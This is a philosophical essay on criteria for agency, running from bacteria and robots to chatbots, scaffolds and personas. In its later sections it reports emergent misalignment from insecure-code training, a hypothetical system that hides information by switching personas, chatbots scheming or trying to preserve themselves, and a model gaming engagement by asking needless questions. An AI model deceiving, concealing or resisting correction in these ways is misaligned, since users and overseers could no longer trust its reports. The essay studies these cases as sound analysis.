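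Sloman's examples are emotion and awareness, but his reasoning would also imply that there are several kinds of agency. A purely reactive robot can swerve around a box, but it can't hesitate between two routes, because hesitating requires considering both. A robot with a deliberative layer can hesitate, but it would need something like meta-management to evaluate its hesitation and decide that the choice isn't worth so much thought.

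Sloman considers it pointless to ask which definition of a mental concept is correct. He would rather ask which architecture a system has and which concepts that architecture supports. These questions have answers, but they may be hard to find. A system's behaviour doesn't always reveal its architecture, because most of its internal processes have no direct effect on what it does. Examining the hardware may not help much either, since the same software can run on very different machines.

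A supporter of Newell could reply that something must make all of these systems agents. A sailing ship and a steamship need different equipment and can fail in different ways, but we can say what a ship is without mentioning sails or boilers. Sloman would answer that many mental words, such as "intelligence", refer to a loose cluster of abilities, with no particular set being necessary or sufficient. It is hard to tell whether "agency" is such a word. Chai and Railton treat it like one when they describe it as a profile of seven capacities, but "the capacity to act in pursuit of goals" is a single capacity that a reactive robot and a person might share.

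Suppose engineers replace a robot's deliberative layer with a table of everything that layer would have sent to the other layers in any situation. The robot still does what its goals and knowledge would lead us to expect, so we can still use Newell's principle to predict its behaviour. On Sloman's view, it can no longer consider possible futures, and concepts such as hesitation no longer apply to it, though it might still be a reactive agent. If the engineers instead moved the original programs to a different chip, Newell's principle would still work and, on Sloman's view, the robot could still consider possible futures. Newell holds that any version of one level can support any version of the next, and Sloman's concepts depend on how the software is organised, whatever hardware it runs on.

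## A bacterium and a robot that copies its movements

On both Newell's account and Sloman's, it doesn't matter what a robot is made of or whether it needs anything to survive. Some biologists and philosophers think these accounts leave out what makes an organism an agent. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case because it seems to look for food but moves by a rule simple enough for a robot to copy.

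*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight stiff filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles*, staying in about the same place but turning to face a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and covers 35 micrometres, and a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. In a thin liquid, the new direction differs from the old one by 68 degrees on average.

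The cell moves towards food by changing how long it runs, not by steering. If the concentration of an attractant such as sugar rises during a run, the cell becomes less likely to tumble, so the run lasts longer. Suppose for simplicity that each run is equally likely to point straight towards the food or straight away from it, and that runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. At 35 micrometres a second, the cell gains 17.5 micrometres for each pair of runs, one in each direction. Including two tumbles, the pair takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell drifts towards the food at about 6.5 micrometres a second, although nothing in it records where the food is.

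To detect a rise, the cell must compare the current concentration with that of a few seconds ago. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry behind this comparison. When an attractant binds to the cell's receptors, the cell produces less of the signal that makes it tumble. Enzymes also add small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors or remove them. These tags serve as the memory, and they bring the rate of tumbling back to normal if the concentration stops changing. The cell therefore responds to changes in concentration rather than to the absolute level, as *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* explains. A much longer memory would probably help little, because random jostling by the water can turn a cell as much as 90 degrees off course in ten seconds.

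Biologists have modelled this system with as many as 158 differential equations, but according to *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*, one or two are often enough for the pathways that mainly control swimming. Suppose an engineer programs such a model into a tiny swimming robot with a sugar sensor and a battery. At the same sugar concentrations, the robot runs and tumbles just as the bacterium does, and nobody could tell their tracks apart, even though the robot gets its energy from the battery and has no use for sugar.

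Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, would count both the bacterium and the robot as agents. They adopt Russell and Norvig's broad definition of an agent and list microorganisms and robots together.

### Agency as self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reach a different conclusion in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in an environment, and they derive three conditions from it.

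*Individuality* means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are bolted together, but Barandiaran and colleagues think its unity otherwise depends on what a designer or observer wants from it. A bacterium's chemical reactions, by contrast, build the membrane that keeps those reactions together. They add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, without end. This shows at most that *some* agents must draw their own boundaries, and those agents could then draw the robot's.

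*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind carries it. They also considered statistical measures of influence. However, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with the air in almost the same way once they have left the edge. They settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction:

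d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)  
d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)  
Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the agent's state, *E* the environment's state, and *Q* the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form. The equation for Δ*p* breaks this symmetry, because for some period *T* the agent changes some of the conditions. The diver's legs end her contact with the rock, and gravity then makes her fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often has to choose what counts as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, and Abel and colleagues argue that every part of such a definition involves a choice of this kind.

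*Normativity* means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A bacterium that swims away from its food does fail, because the reactions that make it up will eventually stop. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
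| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on the person concerns only the tremors, and the verdict on the kitten only the warming.

They then combine the conditions. A system is an agent, for a particular kind of interaction with its environment, if:

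1. it is a network of processes that depend on one another and on conditions in the environment, so that any one of them would run down if it were cut off from the rest, and
2. it changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes.

A candle flame comes close to meeting the network requirement, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But the flame does nothing to get more wax when the candle burns low.

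The robot is further from being an agent than the flame. Its battery and casing don't produce each other, and either would last for years in a drawer. Reaching the sugar does nothing to maintain them. The biologist Johannes Jaeger claims more generally that artificial "agents" only mimic agency.

The definition has some intuitive support. Suppose someone wires the sugar sensors backwards, so that the robot and the bacterium both swim away from sugar. The bacterium would starve, but the robot would be no worse off, and its only failure would be that it no longer did what the engineer wanted. But Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that an insect-like robot seems to be a minimal agent, so their definition conflicts with one common intuition while fitting others.

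*E. coli* itself may not qualify as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that the organism as a whole must regulate its behaviour. A part that follows its own fixed norm, whatever state the rest is in, would be more like an outside constraint. The pathway from receptors to flagella is a specialised part, and in their table the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. If a starving cell and a well-fed one responded to sugar in exactly the same way, the response would resemble a reflex, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes count as agency.

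The definition also has trouble with mistakes. A bacterium might swim towards an attractant that it can't use, which wouldn't help to maintain anything. Taken literally, the definition would then mean that the bacterium wasn't acting, when it would be more natural to say that it was acting and failing. The definition should probably require only that such changes *usually* help to maintain the system.

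### Agency as a product of learning

In a 1999 article about machines, plants and animals, the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that how a system came to be organised as it is forms part of what makes it an agent. Garrabrant, by contrast, looked in a system's history for agent-like architecture.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that likes the taste of red pellets. Red pellets put the bird's visual system into a certain state, and the bird learns to peck in response to that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state has then become a simple belief that a red pellet is there, and pecking is an action because that belief governs it.

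Dretske contrasts such cases with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but the plant didn't learn to respond this way. The same seems true of *E. coli*. Its chemical memory stores recent concentrations, but evolution, not the cell's own experience, connected its receptors to its flagella. Dretske's condition therefore seems to exclude the bacterium as well as the robot.

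Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be required, when evolution or design can produce the same connections. Butlin thinks more can be said in defence of the requirement, but he accepts it in order to raise a different problem. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, it developed internal patterns that correlated with, for example, pictures of pandas, and came to answer "panda" because of those patterns. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

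Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet's answers have no effect on which image comes next, so it can't learn to give one answer for the sake of what follows. In reinforcement learning, a program's actions affect the situations it meets later. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program adjusts its estimate to reduce this error:

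*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimate there. The number *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the engineer replaces the swimming robot's fixed rule with Q-learning and rewards it for reaching sugar. It can stay at a small patch worth 2 points, or enter a channel that contains no sugar but leads to a patch worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half of the error. On the first trip through the channel, entering it brings no reward, so the estimate for entering stays at zero. Swimming on to the rich patch brings 10 points, so the estimate for that step rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for entering the channel is

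0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

and the estimate for entering rises to 2.25. That is already more than the small patch is worth, so the robot will start to cross empty water for the sake of what lies beyond it.

Butlin calls this *instrumental* behaviour and argues that it makes the robot an agent. On his view, an agent must respond selectively to its inputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how its outputs lead to later rewards. A program that keeps everything it has learned in lookup tables can qualify, but a delivery cart that only plans routes on a map it was given doesn't, because it hasn't learned anything. Butlin leaves biological cases for later work, but says it would count in favour of his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. *E. coli* would then fall among the non-agents, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues count it as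 an agent.

### Whose goal is it?

The engineer chose the learning robot's reward, so one might doubt that the goal is the robot's own. Barandiaran and colleagues say researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function someone else has fixed.

Butlin replies that learning can give rise to norms in much the same way as natural selection. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, and on a widely held view this is why a heart has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, an action persists in a learning program because of the reward it led to. A heart has a function but isn't an agent. But Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives the *whole system* a goal, because we can explain the system's sequences of actions by how they contribute to reward.

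Bacteria didn't choose their needs either. Desmond and Huneman note in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* that biologists explain what organisms do by their genes and by natural selection, as well as by the organisms' own agency. If a goal can't belong to a robot because it came from outside, it is hard to see why needs produced by natural selection should belong to the bacterium.

Barandiaran and colleagues answer that the norm is the bacterium's own because the bacterium will cease to exist if it keeps failing to meet it, regardless of how it came to be that way. The learning robot can go without reward indefinitely. This seems to me the more important difference, but it concerns how the two systems are organised now rather than where their goals came from.

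On Butlin's view, whether something is an agent depends on its past. Suppose the engineer trains another robot to imitate the learning robot by giving it many situations and the right move for each. It ends up making the same moves, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training never depended on what the moves led to. He also accepts that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. This is hard to accept if agency is a capacity, because the replica could immediately do everything the person can.

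If the engineer copied the learning robot's program into a new machine, the new machine would presumably be an agent, because the same learning would explain what it does. But that learning also helps to explain what the imitator does, since it produced the examples. Butlin also needs to say why inheriting the results of learning preserves agency in the new machine but not in the imitator.

### A grade of information processing

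Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that requires neither self-maintenance nor learning. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but always transforms its input by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

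*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ  
*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

*I*ₜ is the input at time *t*, *R*ₜ is the response, *T*ₜ is the rule that turns the input into the response, and *ε*ₜ is random noise. *G* determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues argue that every agent must be a Class III system, although a Class III system need not be an agent.

They simulated one device of each class: a thermostatic switch, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current applied to it earlier), and a modified memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each device a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and measured how strongly the output followed the input in successive four-second windows. This strength stayed constant in the switch, settled to a constant level in the ordinary memristor, and kept changing in the modified one.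 A simple electrical component can therefore meet the condition without metabolism.

The copying robot follows the same rule as the bacterium, so this condition gives no reason to treat them differently. Which class they belong to is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The chemical tags on the bacterium's receptors could count as part of either its rule or its state, as could Menace's beads and the settings that control the modified memristor's sensitivity. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference, because they want it to be an objective feature of a system. But they need a principled way to separate a system's state from its rule, and their lists of examples put on/off thermostats in both Class I and Class II.

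Their tests also have a limitation that they find in other approaches. They argue that behaviour can't establish agency, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but their own measurements use only a device's inputs and outputs.

### Self-maintenance without the chemistry

Living cells are the main example in *Defining Agency*, but Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency, not necessary, so an agent need not have a metabolism. The processes that sustain one another might be chemical reactions, patterns of activity in a nervous system, or habits. A habit, for instance, might fade without practice but also lead someone into situations where they practise it. In 2009, they considered robots with this kind of self-sustaining behaviour an almost unexplored possibility.

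Suppose the engineer keeps the bacterium's organisation but changes the material, building a robot out of plastic parts that wear out within hours. The robot turns sugar into replacements for all of its parts, including the ones that make the replacements, and it swims by the bacterium's rule. It has to find sugar to go on existing. If its search for sugar depends on the state of the whole system, it is an agent by the 2009 definition. It would still be one if its parts were made of another material that wore out and needed replacing in the same way. But if the engineer kept the program and used parts that never wore out, the robot would no longer be an agent, even though it swam exactly as before.

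If Barandiaran and colleagues are right, self-maintenance is part of the nature of agency, and the chemistry of *E. coli* is one implementation of it. A dependence view that requires the chemistry itself then fails unless its supporters can say what the chemistry adds. They could argue that no other material can maintain itself. That may be true, but it would only limit which systems can be agents, just as the properties of steam prevent anyone from making a mousetrap out of it.

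The requirement of self-maintenance survives as a claim about how a system is organised. It is stricter than Sloman's requirement, because only the plastic robot counts as an agent under it, even though the copying robot runs the same program. It is less clear whether a bacterium simulated on a computer is an agent. Its simulated reactions sustain one another, but the computer would keep running if they all stopped. Someone who thinks the physical machine must be at risk will deny that the simulation is an agent, while someone who accepts patterns of activity as processes in their own right might allow that it is.

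A dependence view about history survives too, because even the most detailed description of how a system works now doesn't include how it came to work that way. This view doesn't require any particular material either, since both brains and chips can learn. The processing condition that Kagan and colleagues propose never depended on material, and it could be combined with a requirement of self-maintenance or learning.

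Requiring both self-maintenance and a history of learning would exclude *E. coli*, which hasn't learned how to find food, and the learning robot, which doesn't need food. An animal that learns where to find its food would meet both requirements.

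## A chatbot: which part of the system is the agent

A bacterium and a swimming robot each have a body, so it is clear what we are asking about when we ask whether they are agents. It is less clear with a chatbot. Suppose a customer asks one to plan a trip to Lisbon. The replies seem to come from something with its own name and manner. The system also includes a file of numbers, a few hundred machines that run it, thousands of other conversations, and software that passes text between them. If something here has the goal of getting the customer to Lisbon, it could be any of these, or several of them together.

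### One file, 50,000 conversations

A large language model consists mainly of its *weights*, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Given some text, a computer uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

The weights stay the same throughout the conversation. The customer's first message affects the second reply only because the software resends the whole conversation each time. The machine that wrote the first reply doesn't need to keep anything from the conversation, so a different machine with the same weights can write the next one. Each machine also works on other people's conversations at the same time.

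Suppose the company has one model, 200 running copies of it and 50,000 open conversations, or 250 per copy. In most of the conversations somebody is reading or typing, so suppose the copies are generating replies in only 2% of them at any moment. That makes 1,000 replies in progress, five per copy. The conversations belong to 30,000 customers, each with a scaffold that keeps notes from one conversation to the next. In 500 of the conversations, the chatbot plays an invented character instead of its usual one, and each of these invented characters is different.

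| What counts as one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| A running copy | 200 |
| A character, wherever it appears | 501 |
| A conversation with a reply in progress | 1,000 |
| A customer's scaffold, with its notes | 30,000 |
| An open conversation | 50,000 |

These numbers are compatible, just as one novel can have ten thousand copies. But the choice between them matters once we ascribe goals. Suppose one customer uses the chatbot to sell a car and another uses it to buy the same car. If the model is the agent, it has two conflicting goals, a high price and a low price, whereas if each conversation is an agent, there are two agents with one goal each.

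*The Pando Problem* points out that talk of an AI system scheming, or trying to preserve its goals, implies that some individual is doing so. When a mountaineer reaches the top of Everest, there is no need to ask whether the body or the mind got there, because the two go together. The individual is harder to identify in Pando, a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that are all one clone, which a botanist could count as one plant or 47,000. Similarly, a chatbot that "tries to save itself" might be trying to save the weights, the character or only the current conversation.

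### The conversation as the agent

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to threads of conversation. He calls them *quasi-agents*, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A chatbot quasi-believes that the flight leaves at nine if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. The intentional stance uses the same test, but also claims that passing it is enough for real belief. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some. The concept lets him ask *what* has quasi-beliefs before settling whether they are real beliefs.

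Others are more willing to attribute real beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when a model's words refer to something new, these states explain the behaviour more easily than the details of the model's implementation do. Anyone who gives some credence to an interpretationist view like Dennett's should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have them. The argument leaves open whether the states belong to the model or to a conversation.

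Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, describes how Chalmers narrows down the candidates:

- **The model.** The weights are only numbers, and they do nothing until a machine runs them.
- **A hardware instance.** One machine serves many conversations, and one conversation can pass through many machines.
- **A virtual instance.** This is a running copy of the model that several machines carry out in turn, much as if the customer had a private copy that kept moving. But the company can switch to another model partway through, and this doesn't seem to replace the interlocutor.
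- **A thread.** This is what remains when the machines and the model can both change, and it is the candidate Chalmers prefers.

A thread is a series of stages, each the *successor* of the one before. An instance *I′* is the successor of *I* if the software sends *I′* the conversation that *I* had, together with *I*'s latest input and output. Suppose copy 17 suggests three flights to Lisbon, copy 112 compares them, and copy 17 then drafts the itinerary. The thread is

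(copy 17, turn 1) → (copy 112, turn 2) → (copy 17, turn 3)

What copy 17 does for other customers in the meantime belongs to other threads.

If the same conversation continues on a different machine, hardly anyone would say that a different agent has taken over, so the particular machine is a matter of implementation. The answer is less clear if the model changes. A new model might continue the conversation smoothly but give much more weight to cost than to comfort. On Chalmers's account, this would be one interlocutor whose quasi-desires had changed. Someone who individuates agents by their goals could equally say that a new agent had inherited the old one's notes.

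The account resembles psychological theories of personal identity, on which a person continues through memory and other mental connections rather than through the body. Chalmers is sympathetic to these theories, but they have a well-known problem with branching. If the customer asks for a second version of a reply, two successors share the same history. One might recommend the plane and the other the train. They aren't the same agent as each other, so they can't both be the agent that existed before the split. We could say that two threads shared a beginning, but then the number of agents at turn 1 depends on whether the customer later asks for a second version. Chatbot users create such branches every day, though for people they are mostly thought experiments.

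Congdon thinks the thread is the right answer for anyone who accepts talk of an interlocutor, but he doubts that threads have much unity. Some versions of GPT-5 send each message to one of several internal models. In many models, different tokens use different subsets of the weights. Two companies' models could even take turns, token by token, and Congdon expects the text would remain coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that if threads exist, they exist at the scale of a single token, when the weights process the text so far to produce the next token. At 40 tokens a second per reply, the company's 1,000 replies in progress would then involve 40,000 such threads every second.

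This division seems too fine for agency. A step that lasts a fortieth of a second contributes to planning a trip but doesn't plan it. The steps belong together because each one continues the work of the earlier ones, which is also a reason to group them by conversation. But Congdon is right that the machinery doesn't mark the conversation as a unit. If the customer tells the chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, the thread continues, but nearly everything that made the chatbot seem like one interlocutor disappears.

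The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the persisting interlocutor an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* disputes this with Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world implement the cart, much as they implement a conversation, yet the customer's items stay in it. This shows that something can persist while the machines running it change. The cart is also virtual rather than fictional. A chatbot likewise differs from a fictional character such as Frodo, because it responds to each customer's own words. But a shopping cart pursues no goals, so the comparison supports the claim that the interlocutor persists, not that it is an agent.

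Others also draw the boundary at the conversation, but for different purposes. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Simon argues that beliefs and desires belong to agents, roughly one per conversation, and that it is a mistake to look for a single set belonging to the whole model. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a similar view about welfare, on which every conversation has its own subject whose interests might count. On that view, the company in the example would have 50,000 subjects to consider instead of one.

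We could also draw the agent's boundary around the parts of a system that training rewards together. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes sharing a model from sharing a context, internal activity or reward. Suppose Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation, and training rewards them jointly. They share a context and a reward but no weights. Now suppose two GPT conversations work on different halves of a maths problem, and each earns reward only if the combined answer is good. They share weights and a reward but not a context. In both cases, training encourages each side to help the other. Shared reward may therefore be a better guide than a shared conversation to which parts of a system will work towards one goal.

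### Characters and the model that produces them

The same weights can produce text in the voice of a travel agent, a pirate or a villain, which suggests the character may be a better candidate for agency than the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play, so we can use everyday psychological words without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) presents a related view, in which the model is a simulator that generates many possible characters at once. The text so far fits some of these characters better than others, and each further sentence narrows the range of characters that fit.

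*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, develops this idea and credits earlier versions to the pseudonymous writer janus, Murray Shanahan and others. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. To continue a story in which David wants the same job as his former colleague Linda, it has to track what each of them knows and wants, so it learns to model many characters, or *personas*. Further training, called *post-training*, then refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to David and Linda, but that it can be risky to ascribe them to the model itself.

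Their best evidence comes from training that generalises in unexpected ways. When researchers trained a model to respond to simple programming requests with insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the code mentioned harm. A person who secretly adds security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training may have shifted the model towards a malicious character. The training did not have this wider effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues review, found an internal pattern in GPT-4o that strengthened or weakened such behaviour when they adjusted it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

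If this account is right, the model might implement an agent without being one, as a computer can run a chess program without itself wanting to win. Marks and colleagues compare several views about this. On the *operating system* view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and all the agency belongs to the characters. On the *shoggoth* view, the model is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. (A shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction, which people draw wearing a friendly mask.)

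They also describe a *router* view, in which training creates a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so the system hides information although none of its characters is deceiving anyone. Someone who examined only the characters would miss the concealment, because the whole system produces it, just as a whole system produced the detour that Brooks's robot made around a box.

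Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is correct. They report, as evidence against the shoggoth view, that models seem to have no goals of their own outside a chat. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. But networks that start with random weights can learn to play superhuman chess by reinforcement learning alone, with no characters to draw on. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise in a network without a persona, and more post-training gives it more opportunity to arise. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they call this an impression.

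They liken the model to an author, but an author is an agent with reasons for writing. Their comparison with an operating system assumes that the engine has no aims, which is the point in dispute.

It is also unclear why the Assistant should count as an agent if Linda doesn't. The model represents Linda as wanting a promotion, but nobody thinks anyone actually wants it. One difference is that the Assistant's words are replies to a real person and can change what that person does. Another difference depends on the software around the model. If a program carried out every action that the story ascribed to Linda, any emails she wrote to David's employer would really be sent. Similarly, if the program let a character playing a thief move real money, the money would be gone even if the theft was described as role-play.

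### One chatbot on five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency with five dimensions, and this makes it possible to compare the candidates without first choosing one.

*Goal-directedness* at its lowest level means seeking or maintaining some state in many different situations, so that ascribing a goal helps to predict the system. At a high level, the system separately represents how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then picks the action with the highest expected value. *Autonomy* starts with the ability to begin acting unprompted, and a highly autonomous system also relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without going through someone else. *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to actions whose benefits come later, and it increases with how far ahead the system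 can plan. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons. Dung counts a system as acting for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them.

Dung says that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it, and that language models without extra equipment lack even minimal efficacy because they only produce text. He also suggests that the goal of accurate text prediction is the best way to predict a sufficiently complex base model. Extending these judgments to the trip to Lisbon gives roughly this profile:

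| Dimension | Model continuing a text | Conversation without tools | Conversation with a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: predicts the text | Minimal: returns to the trip after digressions | Minimal or more: keeps working on the trip for days |
| Autonomy | None | None: waits for each message | Minimal, if a price alert can start it |
| Efficacy | None | None: the customer has to act | Some: can book, perhaps under supervision |
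| Planning | Some, if training rewarded later results | Some, within one conversation | More, because notes carry over |
| Intentionality | Doubtful | Open: can state and revise reasons | Open |

The goal changes between the first two columns. The model's goal, if it has one, is to produce likely text, and a conversation in which the trip goes wrong would serve that goal equally well. The goal of getting someone to Lisbon appears only when we consider the conversation.

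The question of intentionality remains open because a chatbot can write "I chose the early flight because you have a meeting at two" even if the meeting did not affect its choice. To settle the question, researchers would have to find out whether the chatbot's stated reasons match what caused its answer.

Dung says that one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In this table, the conversation with a scaffold therefore has more agency than the one without. Some systems can't be ranked this way, because one can be ahead on efficacy and behind on planning.

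The table leaves out a complication about learning. Dung, following Butlin, counts planning towards agency only if the system learned it. The model learned to plan over months of training, before the conversation about Lisbon began. Either the model's learning also counts as the conversation's, or we have to attribute the planning to the model and the goal to the conversation. Dung calls his account origin-neutral, meaning that evolution and design can both produce agents, and he holds that agents could be made of many materials. But his account still makes agency depend partly on whether a system learned to plan, which is a fact about its past, so it isn't a pure separability view.

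### What the scaffold supplies

The third column scores higher because agency involves several capacities, which can come from different sources. An agent needs *goals*, *situational awareness* (knowing what is going on), *planning capacity* and *implementation capacity* (the means to carry out a plan). People usually have all four, but they often rely on others for some. Someone who hires a management consultant relies on the consultant for planning. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals, which are the patient's. A navigation app can plan a route to any destination without having the goal of getting there.

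In a chat without tools, the model supplies most of the planning and some general knowledge. The customer supplies the goal, checks her calendar, reports the current prices and books the flight. It would be reasonable to call her the agent and the chatbot her adviser.

Now the company adds a scaffold. It stores the goal as a line of text, "arrive in Lisbon by noon on Friday for under 300 euros", and puts this line in front of the model at every step. Other programs can look up flights, read the customer's calendar and make payments. Suppose the chosen flight sells out overnight:

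1. An alert from the airline starts the scaffold.
2. The scaffold sends the model the goal, its notes and the news about the flight.
3. The model writes a request for other flights, and the scaffold runs the search.
4. With the results in front of it, the model chooses an earlier flight for 280 euros.
5. The scaffold makes the payment and adds the booking to its notes.

The model has the same weights as before, but this time the customer was asleep. On its own, the model would not have learned that the flight had sold out, and the airline's alert did not include a plan. If someone deleted the line stating the goal, the model would still plan, but for whatever purpose the remaining text suggested. The system that gets the customer to Lisbon is therefore the model together with its scaffold, and the model is the part that plans.

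A scaffold that can start the model and put an unfinished task back into its input does more than give an existing agent new ways to act. Dung's example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, could be used to object to this, because such a person has very little efficacy but is clearly an agent. However, the person goes on wanting things and thinking about them between conversations, while nothing happens in a chat until the next message arrives.

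The same additions affect what we can say about belief. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) observes that a simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. A system with a camera and a robot's body could look, and we could then say with less caution that it believes the pot is full. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* makes a similar point about desires and selfhood, which might be more reasonable to ascribe to a system with a longer lifetime and a lasting memory. On this view, adding parts around a model, without retraining it, can move a system from role-playing these attributes towards really having them.

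The four capacities don't always separate cleanly. A human adviser can have ulterior motives, and a model might too. If post-training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might ask more questions than it needs to plan a trip, whatever goal the scaffold had stored. Nobody knows yet whether developers can build a very capable general planner that has no goals of its own.

### Do the goals stay the same?

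If a chatbot had the same goals in every conversation and role, that would be a reason to ascribe them to the model. The thread or the character would be a better candidate if the goals changed with the conversation. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found evidence of both stable and changing goals.

Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences show up when it isn't writing as the Assistant. They gave it an unfinished message from a *user*, who promises to set one of two tasks depending on the toss of a coin. In one version, heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated this with five tasks the Assistant likes and five it dislikes, paired in every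 way and with each task on either side of the coin:

5 × 5 × 2 = 50 messages

Across these messages, the model gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability. The version from before post-training usually gave each outcome about 50%.

This suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. It fits the idea that the model itself has acquired preferences, but Marks and colleagues offer two other explanations. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The water supply example is also extreme, and a model could consistently avoid helping with mass murder without having stable preferences about most other things.

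Other results show that a conversation can change how a model behaves. Lu and colleagues (2025), in work that Marks and colleagues summarise, found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. Some conversations, including emotional ones, could move the activity away from the assistant end, and the models then behaved less like assistants. Pushing the activity further from that end seemed to make them "forget" that they were AI assistants. Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for traits such as sycophancy. Instructions, examples in the conversation and further training could strengthen or weaken these traits.

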